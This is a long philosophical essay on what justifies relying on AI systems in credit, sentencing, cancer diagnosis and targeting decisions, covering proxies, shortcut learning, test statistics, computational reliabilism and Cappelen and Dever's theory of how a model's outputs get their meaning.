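# Justifying reliance on AI in decisions about credit, reoffending, cancer and combatants

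## What relying on an AI system takes for granted

Banks, courts, hospitals and armies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, who goes free before trial, whose mole a surgeon cuts out and whom soldiers may attack. Some of these systems are little more than a questionnaire and a formula, while others are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. All of these uses involve delegation, because somebody lets a system's output settle a decision or weigh heavily in it, whether or not a person signs the decision off afterwards. Philosophers, statisticians and lawyers disagree about what would justify this delegation.

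*Making AI Intelligible*, by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024), begins with an invented case in which Lucie applies for a mortgage. Her bank runs her file through a system called SmartCredit, which returns the number 550, and the bank turns her down because of that number. Lucie has three questions. What does "550" mean? What makes it a statement about her creditworthiness, rather than about something else or nothing at all? And why did her file get that number?

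Real applicants already run into the last of these. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, notes in a white paper that more flexible credit models often predict better, but that lenders then find it hard to explain why an applicant got a particular score. Such a lender would probably tell Lucie that the system has a good record, and she could fairly reply that this isn't what she asked. The dispute is mostly about whether the lender's answer is good enough anyway, and it helps to know first where a number like 550 comes from.

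### How training produces a number

Engineers start with a set of past cases. Each case has inputs, the facts the system will use to make its prediction. For a loan applicant, these might be income, debts, years in the job and past payments, all written as numbers. Each case also has a label, the recorded value the system is meant to predict. The system contains weights, numbers that set how much each input counts towards the output, either directly or through several layers of intermediate sums. The weights are arbitrary at the start, so the first outputs are useless.

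The system then computes an output for an old case, and the training program compares it with the label. If the label is 700 and the output is 610, the miss is 90. A common error score is the square of the miss, here 8,100, which makes one large miss count for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. The program averages this error over many cases, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the average, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After enough rounds of this, the outputs are close to the labels.

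A classifier, which sorts cases into kinds such as "cancer" and "harmless", goes through the same loop. Its labels are the names of the kinds. It usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the user chooses a cut-off to turn that number into a verdict.

This loop contains the label but not the target feature, the thing the decision ought to depend on. In Cappelen and Dever's story, SmartCredit's labels are scores that human assessors once gave to applicants, not records of who repaid. A system that matched those labels perfectly would reproduce the assessors' judgments, including their prejudices, and would be no better than they were at picking out people who repay.

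A label of this sort is a proxy, something people measure in place of the target feature because the two usually occur together. Proxies are often unavoidable, and some are excellent, such as a biopsy result for cancer, but others are doubtful. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* that developers often train reoffending models on re-arrests, and that a model that predicts re-arrest accurately may be quite inaccurate about crime.

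### The argument in premises

Cappelen and Dever observe that when people hand such decisions to AI, they presuppose that the systems can track the features people care about: creditworthiness, recidivism, cancer and being a combatant.

1. The decision should depend on some feature of the world. Whether to lend to Lucie should depend on whether she will repay.
2. The decision maker treats the system's output as information about that feature.
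3. The decision maker can justify treating it so only with good reason to think that the output tracks the feature in the cases at hand.
4. Therefore anyone who delegates the decision needs good reason to think that the output tracks the feature in the cases at hand.

A bank could try to avoid this by denying that it treats 550 as information and saying that the number is only a way to ration mortgages, unrelated to Lucie's finances. But then it couldn't also tell her that she is a poor risk, and its shareholders would question the practice. The opening premise is easier to attack than it looks, at least in court, because a judge who sentences people purely for what they did has no use for a forecast of what they will do next, however accurate.

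Tracking is a necessary condition in the argument, but even people who accept every premise disagree about whether it is also sufficient. Coston and colleagues ask for at least three things before an algorithm is used in a high-stakes decision: validity, which is roughly that the system does what it purports to do; compliance with the values of the people it affects; and stability across users, occasions and conditions. A system could track its target very well and still fail on values. A reliabilist, who holds that a reliable process is enough to justify a belief, will want to add little or nothing to tracking.

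### Being about a feature, correlating with it, tracking it

People who talk of what a system "detects" often run together three relations between an output and a feature.

An output is about a feature if it has content, if there is something it concerns and something it conveys about that thing. Cappelen and Dever contrast a sentence with a sock. The sock isn't about anything. The sentence "Lucie will repay" is about Lucie, and it is still about Lucie if she defaults in the first month. So aboutness guarantees nothing as to truth. A horoscope can be about your finances. (How a system's output could come to have content in the first place is a question for the theory of meaning.)

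A feature correlates with an output when, across a collection of cases, the output tends to be high where the feature is present. The correlation can hold in one collection but not in another. Cappelen and Dever do not count a correlation across the training cases as a reliable connection by itself.

Tracking requires more. An output tracks a target feature if, across the cases where the system is used, it varies with the feature and would have differed had the feature been different. The output doesn't have to be about the feature. The depth of a puddle tracks the night's rain, for example, even though the puddle doesn't represent anything.

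The idea comes from Robert Nozick's 1981 account of knowledge, which puts two conditions on a true belief: you would not hold it if it were false, and you would hold it if it were true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives an example of failing each condition. Smith reads tea leaves and correctly concludes that the cat is on the mat, but would have concluded the same if the cat had been elsewhere. Jones correctly believes it is Friday because Johnson is wearing a green shirt, but would not have believed it if Johnson had worn a red one that day.

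Taken strictly, Nozick's conditions cause trouble for any forecast. In Ernest Sosa's well-known objection, a person drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes that it will reach the basement. The person surely knows this, but would still believe it if the bag were going to snag on the way down. Every credit score and every reoffending score is in a similar position, because it is produced before the outcome occurs.

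Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, has a version that copes better, since it puts the conditions in probabilities. Hers concern a person's beliefs. For a system with a yes-or-no output they become:

P(output "no" | feature absent) > s

P(output "yes" | feature present) > t

The upright bar means "given that", and s and t are thresholds that depend on how bad a false alarm or a miss would be for whoever is judging. The upper line corresponds to what medicine calls specificity, and the lower line to what it calls sensitivity. Philosophers, however, use "sensitivity" for the condition in the upper line, which is about false beliefs.

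Every way in which the feature could be absent now counts in proportion to its probability. Roush imagines a freak cosmic ray that vaporises a tree and then takes its place, looking exactly like it. You would be fooled, but this hardly matters because it is so improbable. The possibility that landscapers might haul the tree away matters much more. Likewise, whether a credit score tracks repayment depends a lot on how it scores applicants who lose their jobs, and hardly at all on how it scores applicants ruined by a meteorite.

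Roush allows that a person can also know something without tracking it, by deducing it from other things they know. The third premise needs that qualification, but it doesn't help the bank much, because the bank cannot deduce Lucie's future payments from her file.

### The ink ring

Surgeons sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion that worries them. A clinic might have images of 500 cancers and 500 harmless moles, with ink rings around 90 per cent of the cancers and 10 per cent of the moles. A system that responds only to the ring would label the 450 ringed cancers "cancer" and the 450 unringed moles "harmless", so it would be right for 900 of the 1,000 images. A second system that responds to the lesion itself might also correctly classify 90 per cent of the cancers and 90 per cent of the moles, whether or not they are ringed. At a clinic whose surgeons ring half of the cancers and half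 of the moles, the first system would be right for only half of the images, while the second would still be right for 90 per cent.

| | Cancers with a ring | Moles with a ring | Ring detector right | Lesion detector right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clinic | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% | 90% |
| Other clinic | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 50% | 90% |

At the other clinic, the ring detector performs at chance. It computes the same function of the image as before, and the disease is the same. The only difference is how the surgeons use their pens. The ring is a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is neither the target feature nor a stable sign of it.

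The most common test, the held-out test, would not have given a warning. Developers set aside some cases from the same source as the training data and score the system on those. The ring detector also scores 90 per cent on these cases, because the images come from the same surgeons.

Developers also report the AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. A system no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. With ties counted as half, the ring detector's AUC at the original clinic is 0.90. This happens to equal its share of correct answers, but the two are different measures.

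A system is well calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a risk of 20 per cent, about 20 per cent turn out positive. AUC does not measure this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, but a woman at extremely high risk then appears to need no major surgery. The ring detector can also be well calibrated. Suppose it gives 90 per cent to every image with a ring and 10 per cent to every image without. At the original clinic, 450 of the 500 images with a ring show cancer, as do 50 of the 500 without, so both figures are exactly right.

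If the lesion detector also gives out risks of 90 and 10 per cent, the two systems have identical accuracy, AUC and calibration. But on the 50 cancers without a ring and the 50 moles with one, the ring detector is wrong every time, while the lesion detector is right about 90 times out of 100. Anyone who sorted the images by ink would see this at once, but they would first have to suspect the ink, and real images contain many other features that could mislead a network. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) examined a widely used public collection of 25,331 skin images and found ink marks in 621, rulers in 3,445 and dark borders in 9,187, any of which a network might pick up as a sign of disease. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) photographed the same lesions with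 and without ink, and found that a commercial system's specificity was 84.1 per cent without ink and 45.8 per cent with it.

External validation, which tests a model on cases from other places, times or equipment, is more likely to expose a shortcut. The ovarian model, developed on patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, passed such a test with an AUC of 0.91 on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. But external validation would expose the ring detector only if the surgeons in the new cases used their pens differently. Van Calster and colleagues also insist that good discrimination and calibration can't show that a model should guide decisions, because neither takes account of the consequences of errors. Surgeons who operate aggressively at a 10 per cent risk of malignancy accept up to nine needless major operations for each cancer they treat that way, and an AUC can't show whether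 that trade-off is sensible.

At the original clinic, however, the ring detector meets both of Roush's conditions for any threshold below 0.9. In a sense it does track cancer there, because the ink depends on the surgeon's suspicion, which depends on the disease. The system is therefore accurate but pointless for patients whom a surgeon has already examined. If the clinic used it to screen people before a surgeon had seen them, nobody would have a ring, so the system would output "harmless" for everyone and miss every cancer. Tracking therefore has to hold across the cases where the system is used, and a good score from somewhere else is relevant only to the extent that the two places are alike.

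### Four decisions and four answers

A hospital can often find out by biopsy whether a patient has cancer. A bank wants to know who will repay, but it sees repayment only from the people it lent to. A court wants to know who will commit another crime, but its records show whom the police arrested. After a strike, an army may never learn whether the people it targeted were combatants.

There are four main views of what would justify relying on AI in such decisions. One is that proven reliability is enough, whatever goes on inside the system. Cappelen and Dever hold that the output must mean what its users take it to mean, and that if AI systems can share human concepts, this would partly justify relying on them. Others hold that users must know which features of a case the system responds to, so that they can tell whether it is detecting lesions or rings before patients are harmed. And some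 hold that certain decisions should stay with people even if the system is very good at identifying what it is meant to identify.

All four would reject the ring detector at the other clinic, but they disagree on harder questions. One is whether good test results can show, without an examination of how the system works, that it detects a disease and not something that accompanies it. Another is how far a record of accuracy justifies reliance when nobody observed how the rejected applicants would have behaved, or when the record covers arrests rather than the crimes the decision is about. It is also unclear what would count as a proven record where hardly anyone checks the truth, as with combatants. All of these cases also raise the practical question of whether doctors, judges and loan officers make better decisions with such a system.

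## The view that proven reliability is enough

Alfred, an engineer in a dialogue in Cappelen and Dever's book, would agree with a lender who tells Lucie that its system has a good record. He builds AI systems and sees no use in asking what their outputs mean. To him, a score of 550 matters because reliable software produced it. If people with low scores mostly default and people with high scores mostly repay, he thinks the bank has what it needs.

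Cappelen and Dever later admit that the dialogue was self-serving, because they never helped Alfred to state an alternative to their own view. They call the alternative the No-Content-Just-Evidence view, and illustrate it with StopSignDetector, a system trained on photographs labelled as showing a stop sign or not. On this view, users should treat its output as evidence of a stop sign, without assuming that the output has any content about stop signs. Cappelen and Dever doubt that users can do without content so easily, but the view has many strengths.

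Evidence doesn't need to mean anything. Miners used to carry canaries underground because carbon monoxide overcomes a canary sooner than a man. A canary that drops off its perch isn't making a statement about gas, but the miners were right to run, since canaries drop far more often when there is gas than when there isn't. In general, an output E is evidence for a feature F when

P(E | F) > P(E | not F)

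and the ratio of these two probabilities measures how strong the evidence is. If a detector responds to 95 per cent of photographs with a stop sign and 1 per cent of those without, the ratio is 95. Anyone with enough labelled photographs can estimate both numbers by counting, and needs neither a theory of meaning nor a look inside the system. Roush's two conditions for tracking concern the same numbers: they put a floor under the first and a ceiling on the second.

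### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Medicine offers the best precedent for Alfred's attitude. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that trust in a computer's diagnosis requires no more than accuracy. His opponents want the system, or the expert who relies on it, to show how the finding follows from knowledge of causes, but London replies that doctors often can't do this either. Two of his examples also appear in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which takes the opposite side. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium for decades to stabilise mood, although researchers still can't explain its effect.

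*The Deception of Certainty* also reports London's less familiar point that some therapies had causal explanations which later turned out to be wrong. A doctor who insisted on an explanation would therefore have rejected lithium and accepted some of these therapies. London concludes that the results of rigorous testing are often a better guide than the theories meant to explain them.

The comparison between models and drugs is weaker than it looks. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, quotes London and responds that researchers often expect a drug's effect in a trial to carry over to ordinary practice, but a machine-learning model may do much worse at another hospital in the same city. A lithium tablet is the same in both hospitals and the patients' bodies are much the same, but a model's performance also depends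 on the scanners, the record-keeping and surgeons' pen marks. *Stop comparing spells*, a 2026 defence of reasoning from mechanisms in medicine, adds that such a failure can go unnoticed until a patient comes to harm.

London can accept all of this, since he asks for rigorous testing, not blind trust. Hospitals would just have to retest a model more often than a drug. But his precedents support testing by outcomes, as in a clinical trial of lithium, which compares what happens to patients who take it with what happens to patients who don't. The usual test of an AI system establishes much less, because it only compares the system's outputs with labels.

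### What a held-out test guarantees

Suppose a developer runs a held-out test on 1,000 randomly chosen cases, and the system gets 900 of them right. The observed accuracy p is 0.9, the number of cases n is 1,000, and the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) ≈ 0.019

or about 2 percentage points. The developer can therefore report an accuracy between roughly 88 and 92 per cent. The "95 per cent" describes the method: if many developers each drew their own random thousand and calculated a range in this way, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true accuracy.

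This guarantee assumes little. It holds for a ten-line formula and for a network with billions of weights, and nobody has to know how either works. A developer can narrow the margin by testing more cases, but halving it takes four times as many.

Inferring a system's future reliability from a test assumes that future cases come from the same population as the test cases, and that the developer hasn't used the test cases to choose between versions of the system. Because of the first assumption, the test doesn't measure the system's reliability at a hospital with different scanners, for loan applicants after a recession has begun, for defendants after the police have changed whom they stop, or for people who learn how the system scores them and change their behaviour to suit.

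Even within the right population, the guarantee covers only average accuracy. If 50 of the 1,000 cases come from a small minority and the system gets 35 of those right, its accuracy for the minority is 70 per cent, with a margin of about 13 points, which the overall figure of 90 per cent does not show. An output also counts as right whenever it agrees with the label, even if the label is a poor one.

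More data from the same source won't help. With a million images from the clinic whose surgeons ring most of their cancers, the margin of error would shrink to 0.06 of a percentage point, but the ring detector would still fail at the other clinic. Alfred needs some reason from outside the test to think that the next cases will resemble the tested ones.

### Durán's computational reliabilism

Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, holds in *Beyond transparency* (2025) that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. On his account, an algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. For an algorithm to be reliable, its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it using what he calls reliability indicators.

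Durán calls this view computational reliabilism, after the process reliabilism that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. On Goldman's account, good eyesight in daylight can justify a person's beliefs even if they don't know how eyes work. Durán's opponents are philosophers and computer scientists who look for justification in transparency, that is, in tracing how the algorithm got from its input to its output.

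Durán asks for more than a track record because he thinks of reliability as a propensity. Following William Alston, he takes a reliable instrument to be one that would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases, if those cases came up. A system can have a long and excellent record on a narrow range of cases and still lack this propensity. The ring detector is one such system. The indicators are supposed to show whether a system has the propensity, and Durán sorts them into three types.

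One type is technical performance, which includes accuracy and error rates, how the developers collected their data, how well the algorithm performs in a new domain, and whether similar methods have succeeded before. Durán's cautionary example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses. Its makers hadn't tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop the beam when the software failed.

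Another type is scientific practice, or how far the algorithm incorporates the concepts, theories and expert knowledge of its field. In 2020, researchers using a system from the company BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The system relied on a graph of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs. Durán imagines a second system that picks the same drug by processing data without any of this background. He argues that researchers shouldn't believe the second system's output until they have related it to what they know about the disease and run clinical trials.

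The last type, which he calls the social construction of reliability, consists of the debates, replications and trials through which scientists and others come to accept or reject an algorithm. After the announcement about baricitinib, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses such as herpes, which is dangerous for patients with already weak immune systems. The original team largely agreed, and continuing research on the drug took this limit into account.

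Durán considers good technical performance necessary but not sufficient. He concedes that he has no general rule for weighing the indicators when they conflict. So a bank whose score has an excellent record, but little theory behind it and many critics, can't tell from these definitions whether it may rely on the score.

### The "criminal" faces

To show that accuracy isn't enough, Durán uses a neural network that sorted photographs of men into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Wu and Zhang (2016) describe and defend the study in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. They collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 with no beards or scars. They counted 730 of the men as criminals. Of these, 330 were wanted suspects whose pictures the authorities had published, and a city police department supplied the pictures of the other 400. The 1,126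 pictures of "non-criminals" came from the internet, mostly from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents.

Wu and Zhang cropped the pictures to the face and upper neck, evened out the brightness, and ran a ten-fold cross-validation. This is a held-out test in ten rounds, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set while the system trains on the other nine. The network was right about 89.51 per cent of the photographs, and its AUC was 0.9540. A program that always answered "non-criminal" would have been right about 61 per cent. (Durán says that the network was right about 95 per cent of the time, but he has misread the AUC as a share of correct answers.)

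To check that their network hadn't merely memorised the pictures, the researchers shuffled the labels at random and trained it again. Accuracy dropped to 48 per cent, and they inferred that the two sets of faces really do differ. But accuracy would also drop if only the photographs differed, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and any kind of difference. The researchers also added visual noise to drown out traces of particular cameras, and the network still got 76.88 per cent right at the highest noise level. But other differences between the photographs, such as a relaxed expression for a company website, would also survive some noise.

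Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) make this objection in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*. If the pictures of criminals come from the police and the pictures of non-criminals come from the web, any difference between the two sources matches the labels perfectly, and a network will use it to tell the groups apart. They found a starker example in another study, which had reported 97 per cent accuracy. Every "criminal" picture in that study was a digitised print of a mugshot, and every "non-criminal" picture was a photograph of a live person, saved in a different file format. The network may have detected only the camera that copied the prints.

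They also doubt that faces contain any sign of criminality. A developer might have five photographs of one man, taken before he had ever thought of crime, after he decided to commit one, after he committed it, while he was in prison, and after his release. Labelling only the last two "criminal" would commit the developer to believing that a conviction changes a man's face, while labelling all five would mean believing that some people are born criminals and that their faces show it.

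Wu and Zhang reply to their critics that they never meant anyone to use the classifier, and strongly oppose it. They concede that treating convictions as the truth about who is a criminal was a serious oversight, and that they couldn't control for social class, which probably inflated the results. They also do a sum that Alfred ought to know. They put the share of criminals in the population at 0.36 per cent, the chance that the network flags a criminal at 89 per cent, and the chance that it flags anyone else at 7 per cent. The probability that a flagged man is a criminal is then

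(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 per cent. A ratio of 0.89 to 0.07 is quite strong evidence, and yet about 96 of every 100 men flagged would be innocent. So even if the network had been detecting criminals, an officer who believed its positive outputs would nearly always have been wrong.

Durán gives other reasons for denying that the classifier justifies belief. Developers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing their data and settings. Accurate predictions can also come from a false theory, as when Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move. Above all, the concept of criminality depends on law, economics and psychology, but the network contained only measurements of faces, and Durán calls this kind of work "just a bunch of data analysis".

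His verdict is right, but the case doesn't show what he wants it to. Somebody who cares only about track records can also reject the classifier, because it had no record on criminals and non-criminals photographed in the same way. A harder case would be a classifier that judged 90 per cent of such faces correctly in city after city, for reasons nobody could find. Durán would presumably still ask for a connection with theories of crime, while London, with lithium in mind, might not. But theory would be useful to London too, because it is one of the few ways to judge whether a record from ten cities will hold in an eleventh.

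### Humphreys on rare but grave errors

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, argued in a 2020 talk that even a high success rate isn't enough. Suppose a face recognition system with a nearly flawless history of identifying suspects places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. The mistake hardly changes the system's success rate, but Humphreys holds that if an error is bad enough, we may have to stop calling the system reliable, much as one outrageous blunder can make us doubt that an expert knows the subject. He calls these statistically insignificant but serious errors. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) quotes his objection and tries to answer it.

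Durán's own example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds into a launch. Its guidance software came from the earlier Ariane 4, where it had always worked. The new rocket flew differently, and the number for its horizontal velocity was too large for the space the software allotted to it.

The arithmetic of testing gives Humphreys some further support. If a system makes no grave errors in 1,000 random test cases, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate of grave errors is below about 3 in 1,000. A system with a rate of 3 in 1,000 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of making no grave errors in the test (0.997 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 0.05). A hospital network that then used the system for 100,000 patients could therefore see about 300 grave errors, consistent with the test result.

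Durán's reply begins with random errors, such as a one-off fault in a calculation. He regards these as epistemic bad luck that needn't change anyone's opinion of the algorithm. To find out whether an error was bad luck, the user should run the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If the same grave error recurs, it is very probably systematic.

Rerunning a program can distinguish hardware glitches from systematic mistakes, but it is of little use for the systems at issue here. A trained classifier normally gives the same output each time it receives the same image, so practically all its mistakes will count as systematic. These include mistakes that no system could have avoided, such as missing a cancer that looks exactly like a harmless mole, and rerunning the program can't separate them from mistakes that reveal a flaw.

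Durán attributes systematic errors to faults in the reliability indicators, and he proposes a different remedy for each kind of fault. An indicator may be inadequate, meaning that it holds only under certain conditions. For example, a face recognition system that measures the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw stops being reliable when people wear surgical masks. Durán says that users should then suspend their trust rather than abandon it, and resume when the masks come off or the developers have adapted the method. This is sensible, and people treat their own eyesight the same way in fog. But fog and masks are easy to see, whereas the user of a ring detector has no idea that anything has changed.

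An indicator may also be incorrect, as facial measurements are for criminality. For such cases Durán proposes an anti-defeat clause, under which a person may keep relying on an indicator unless a better one is available that would undermine the belief in the output. If there is one, the person must revise their view. If the old indicator is defeated, they must adopt the new one, provided that nothing defeats it too. He applies the clause to Ariane 5 because nobody can rerun a launch. But it would have protected the rocket only if an engineer had thought of the better indicator before take-off.

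Finally, an indicator may be missing. NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. No one had considered this possibility when assessing the system. Durán would give the community of experts and users the final say, so that they can debate the output, check it against the patient's history, and override earlier judgments that the algorithm was reliable or unreliable. He admits that checking every output would defeat the system's purpose, so he would reserve this scrutiny for critical outputs, such as an accusation of drug shopping. But then a doctor who receives such an accusation isn't supposed to believe it merely because a reliable algorithm produced it, which means that reliability isn't enough where an error would be grave.

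Durán is more convincing when he says that Humphreys demands too much. Every method, including human judgment, makes mistakes, and some will be terrible. If one terrible mistake were enough to disqualify a method, we would have none left to use. He adds that an error can be confined to certain cases, so the danger of baricitinib to patients with weak immune systems is no reason to distrust the system's advice about everyone else.

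So the reply refutes the claim that a single grave error must destroy a system's standing. But it is little help to someone deciding in advance whether to delegate, because most of its remedies work only after somebody has noticed the error. The person deciding needs to know how bad the possible errors are and how much reliability would make up for them, and a count of true outputs doesn't include either.

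### How reliable, and for whom

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, conclude that the rate of true beliefs that counts as "reliable" has to rise with the moral stakes. They draw on a pair of stories from the theory of knowledge. You drive past your bank on a Friday, see a long queue, and decide to pay in a cheque on Saturday, because you remember that the bank opens then. If a delay would cost you a small fine, most people will say that you know the bank will be open. If a delay would be disastrous, they are more reluctant to say so and think you ought to check the opening hours, although your memory is equally good in both stories. Philosophers call this effect of stakes on knowledge pragmatic encroachment. Schmidt and Blatt also conclude that false alarms, misses and errors about particular social groups may each need their own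 limit.

A simple calculation shows how steep the rise can be. Suppose that acting on a true output brings a benefit B, acting on a false one does harm H, and doing nothing changes nothing. Acting is worthwhile on average only if the probability that the output is true exceeds

H / (H + B)

If relying on a false output would do nine times as much harm as relying on a true one would do good, the output must be more than 90 per cent likely to be true. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, it must be more than 99 per cent likely. Some philosophers reject pragmatic encroachment, the view that the stakes affect what you know, and say they affect only what you should do. This disagreement hardly matters for delegation, because the question is what the bank or the hospital should do.

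This answers Humphreys better than Durán's rules do, because a rare error counts in proportion to its harm. A system can therefore be accurate enough to sort holiday photographs but far too inaccurate to identify suspects, and this can be judged before anyone is wrongly arrested. The judgment requires an estimate of how often grave errors happen, and a test of 1,000 cases may be much too small to provide one.

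Schmidt and Blatt also object to calling an algorithm reliable by itself, because beliefs form in people, and the same output can lead one person to a true belief and another to a false one. They work on KIARA, a project developing a robot to help the emergency services deal with hazards such as dirty bombs. When the robot's screen displays "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, whereas somebody who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot also maps radiation, but the map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so a police officer who doesn't know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory. Any assessment of the robot therefore has to include the officers who will use it and their training.

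The assessor also needs reasons to believe that the system is reliable, although a strict reliabilist would say that a belief can be justified even if nobody knows that the process behind it is reliable. A hospital that switched on an untested system would be reckless even if the system turned out to be good. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want the people who rely on a system to be able to defend its reliability to others. Most users can't do this alone, and neither can the people whom the decisions affect, so both groups need certifiers, which are institutions that examine systems by public standards and are themselves open to criticism.

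The certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which describes the system's main parts, the crucial design choices, the problems its developers foresee and the steps they have taken against them. Without it, a certifier would have little idea what kinds of error to look for. Schmidt and Blatt accept that people may sometimes rely on a system whose individual outputs nobody can explain, but they conclude that computational reliabilism can't entirely avoid the demand for transparency. Durán's treatment of the criminal faces supports this conclusion. His better indicator excludes facial traits, and an assessor can't apply it without knowing that the network uses them.

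## The view that the output must mean what we take it to mean

A bank's system might pass every test a certifier could devise, and the bank might still be unable to tell Lucie what "550" means. Alfred thinks the bank doesn't need to be able to tell her. Cappelen and Dever reply that the bank takes the number to mean that she is a high risk, and that its reliance on the number depends on the number actually meaning this. So they need a theory of how a number from a trained network could mean anything about a person.

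The obvious place to look is inside SmartCredit, among the weights and intermediate sums. They expect little from that search, because they are externalists about content: they hold that what an output means depends on the history and surroundings of the system, and not only on what happens inside it. (Philosophers also call reliabilism "externalist", but reliabilism is about what justifies a belief, not about what anything means.)

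### From names to scores

The theory starts from Saul Kripke's account of names in *Naming and Necessity*, which holds that the description a speaker associates with a name doesn't settle whom the name refers to. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke asks us to imagine that an unknown man called Schmidt did the work and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. Somebody who then says "Gödel proved the theorem" is still talking about Gödel, so what they say is false. If the description settled the reference, they would be saying something true about Schmidt.

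According to Kripke, an initial anchoring and a chain of use settle who a name refers to. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them and intend to use it for the same person, and they pass it on to others who do the same. A speaker at the far end of the chain refers to Gödel because the chain leads back to him, even if the speaker knows nothing about the chain and everything they believe about Gödel is wrong.

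Words for kinds of things work similarly. People might have anchored "gold" to a heap of samples that included some fool's gold. On Kripke's account, the word still refers to the substance that almost all of the samples share, so the fool's gold among them was never gold.

SmartCredit cannot name things as parents name a baby, and it presumably has no intention to use a number as anyone used it before. Cappelen and Dever think the problem lies with the theories, which philosophers built around human speakers, and they propose removing the requirements that only humans could meet. In their version, training anchors the meaning of the outputs. SmartCredit gives the outputs it does because its developers trained it on cases labelled "high risk", and this makes Lucie's result about high risk.

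This implies, strangely, that identical networks can produce the same number with different meanings. Two firms might train identical networks, with the same starting weights, on the same 10,000 files. One firm's labels record who defaulted on a loan and the other's record who moved house within five years, but by chance the same people did both. Both firms would end up with the same weights and the same number for Lucie. One number would be about defaulting and the other about moving house, and an engineer could not tell which was which even by inspecting every weight.

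Anchoring of this kind accounts for the feature, but the score of 550 also has to be about Lucie. If a clerk has merged her file with that of another Lucie, whose payments make up most of the record, it isn't obvious whom the score concerns. The book addresses this problem with the theory of mental files, on which a thought is about whoever supplies information to the thinker's "file" in the right way. Whom the score concerns then depends partly on the aims of the person who reads it. Finally, something has to make the number a judgment that Lucie is a high risk, rather than a mere pairing of a woman with a feature. The book argues that a step counts as applying a feature to a thing because its function is to produce judgments that guide action. In a bank, the number's function is to get somebody to lend or refuse.

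In *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, a mostly admiring review, Mścisławski (2022) complains that the book doesn't sufficiently justify switching from one theory to the next, or explain whether a theory that fails for AI has failed for good. He adds that the book assumes, without defending it, that people design AI systems intentionally whereas nobody designed human beings. His first complaint matters in practice because the theories could disagree. In the case of the merged file, a theory based on the history of the data would take the score to be about the other Lucie, while one based on the function of the score would take it to be about the woman who applied for the mortgage.

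### Choosing between candidate meanings

Cappelen and Dever suggest handling such conflicts by choosing the account of meaning that maximises the interpreter's knowledge. They explain why in a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024). People use names to pass on information about distant things that they track only imperfectly. If a name referred to whatever fitted the speaker's description, much of that information would be about the wrong thing, so names serve this purpose better when a chain of use fixes what they refer to. The philosopher Timothy Williamson had already proposed interpreting speakers in the way that credits them with the most knowledge. But a credit model may not know anything, so Cappelen and Dever apply the principle to the knowledge of whoever reads its output.

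The book tests the theory on mislabelled training cases, fictional ones and bitcoin speculators. Variations on these cases, with numbers added, show how much the theory depends on the guide. In these variations, three banks each train a system on 10,000 files.

At Bank A, a typist enters the wrong label for 200 applicants, in no particular pattern. The output could be about high risk or about what this typist would have typed. Loan officers can use information about high risk but have no use for information about the typist, so the output is about high risk and the 200 labels are mistakes. If the output were about whatever the labels happened to record, no case could be mislabelled.

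Bank B's assessors put all 1,500 applicants from one district in the high-risk pile, though 1,200 of them were good risks. If the system's output means "is a high risk", it will be wrong about four in five of the district's residents. If it means "is a high risk or lives in the district", it will be right about all of them. A guide that only counted true beliefs would favour the second reading, which is absurd, since no loan officer wants to know that or would understand the output that way. The guide therefore has to give weight to what is worth knowing and to what readers would take from the output. A good payer from the district also has a stake in the answer, because she can complain that the bank's output about her is false only if that output is about risk.

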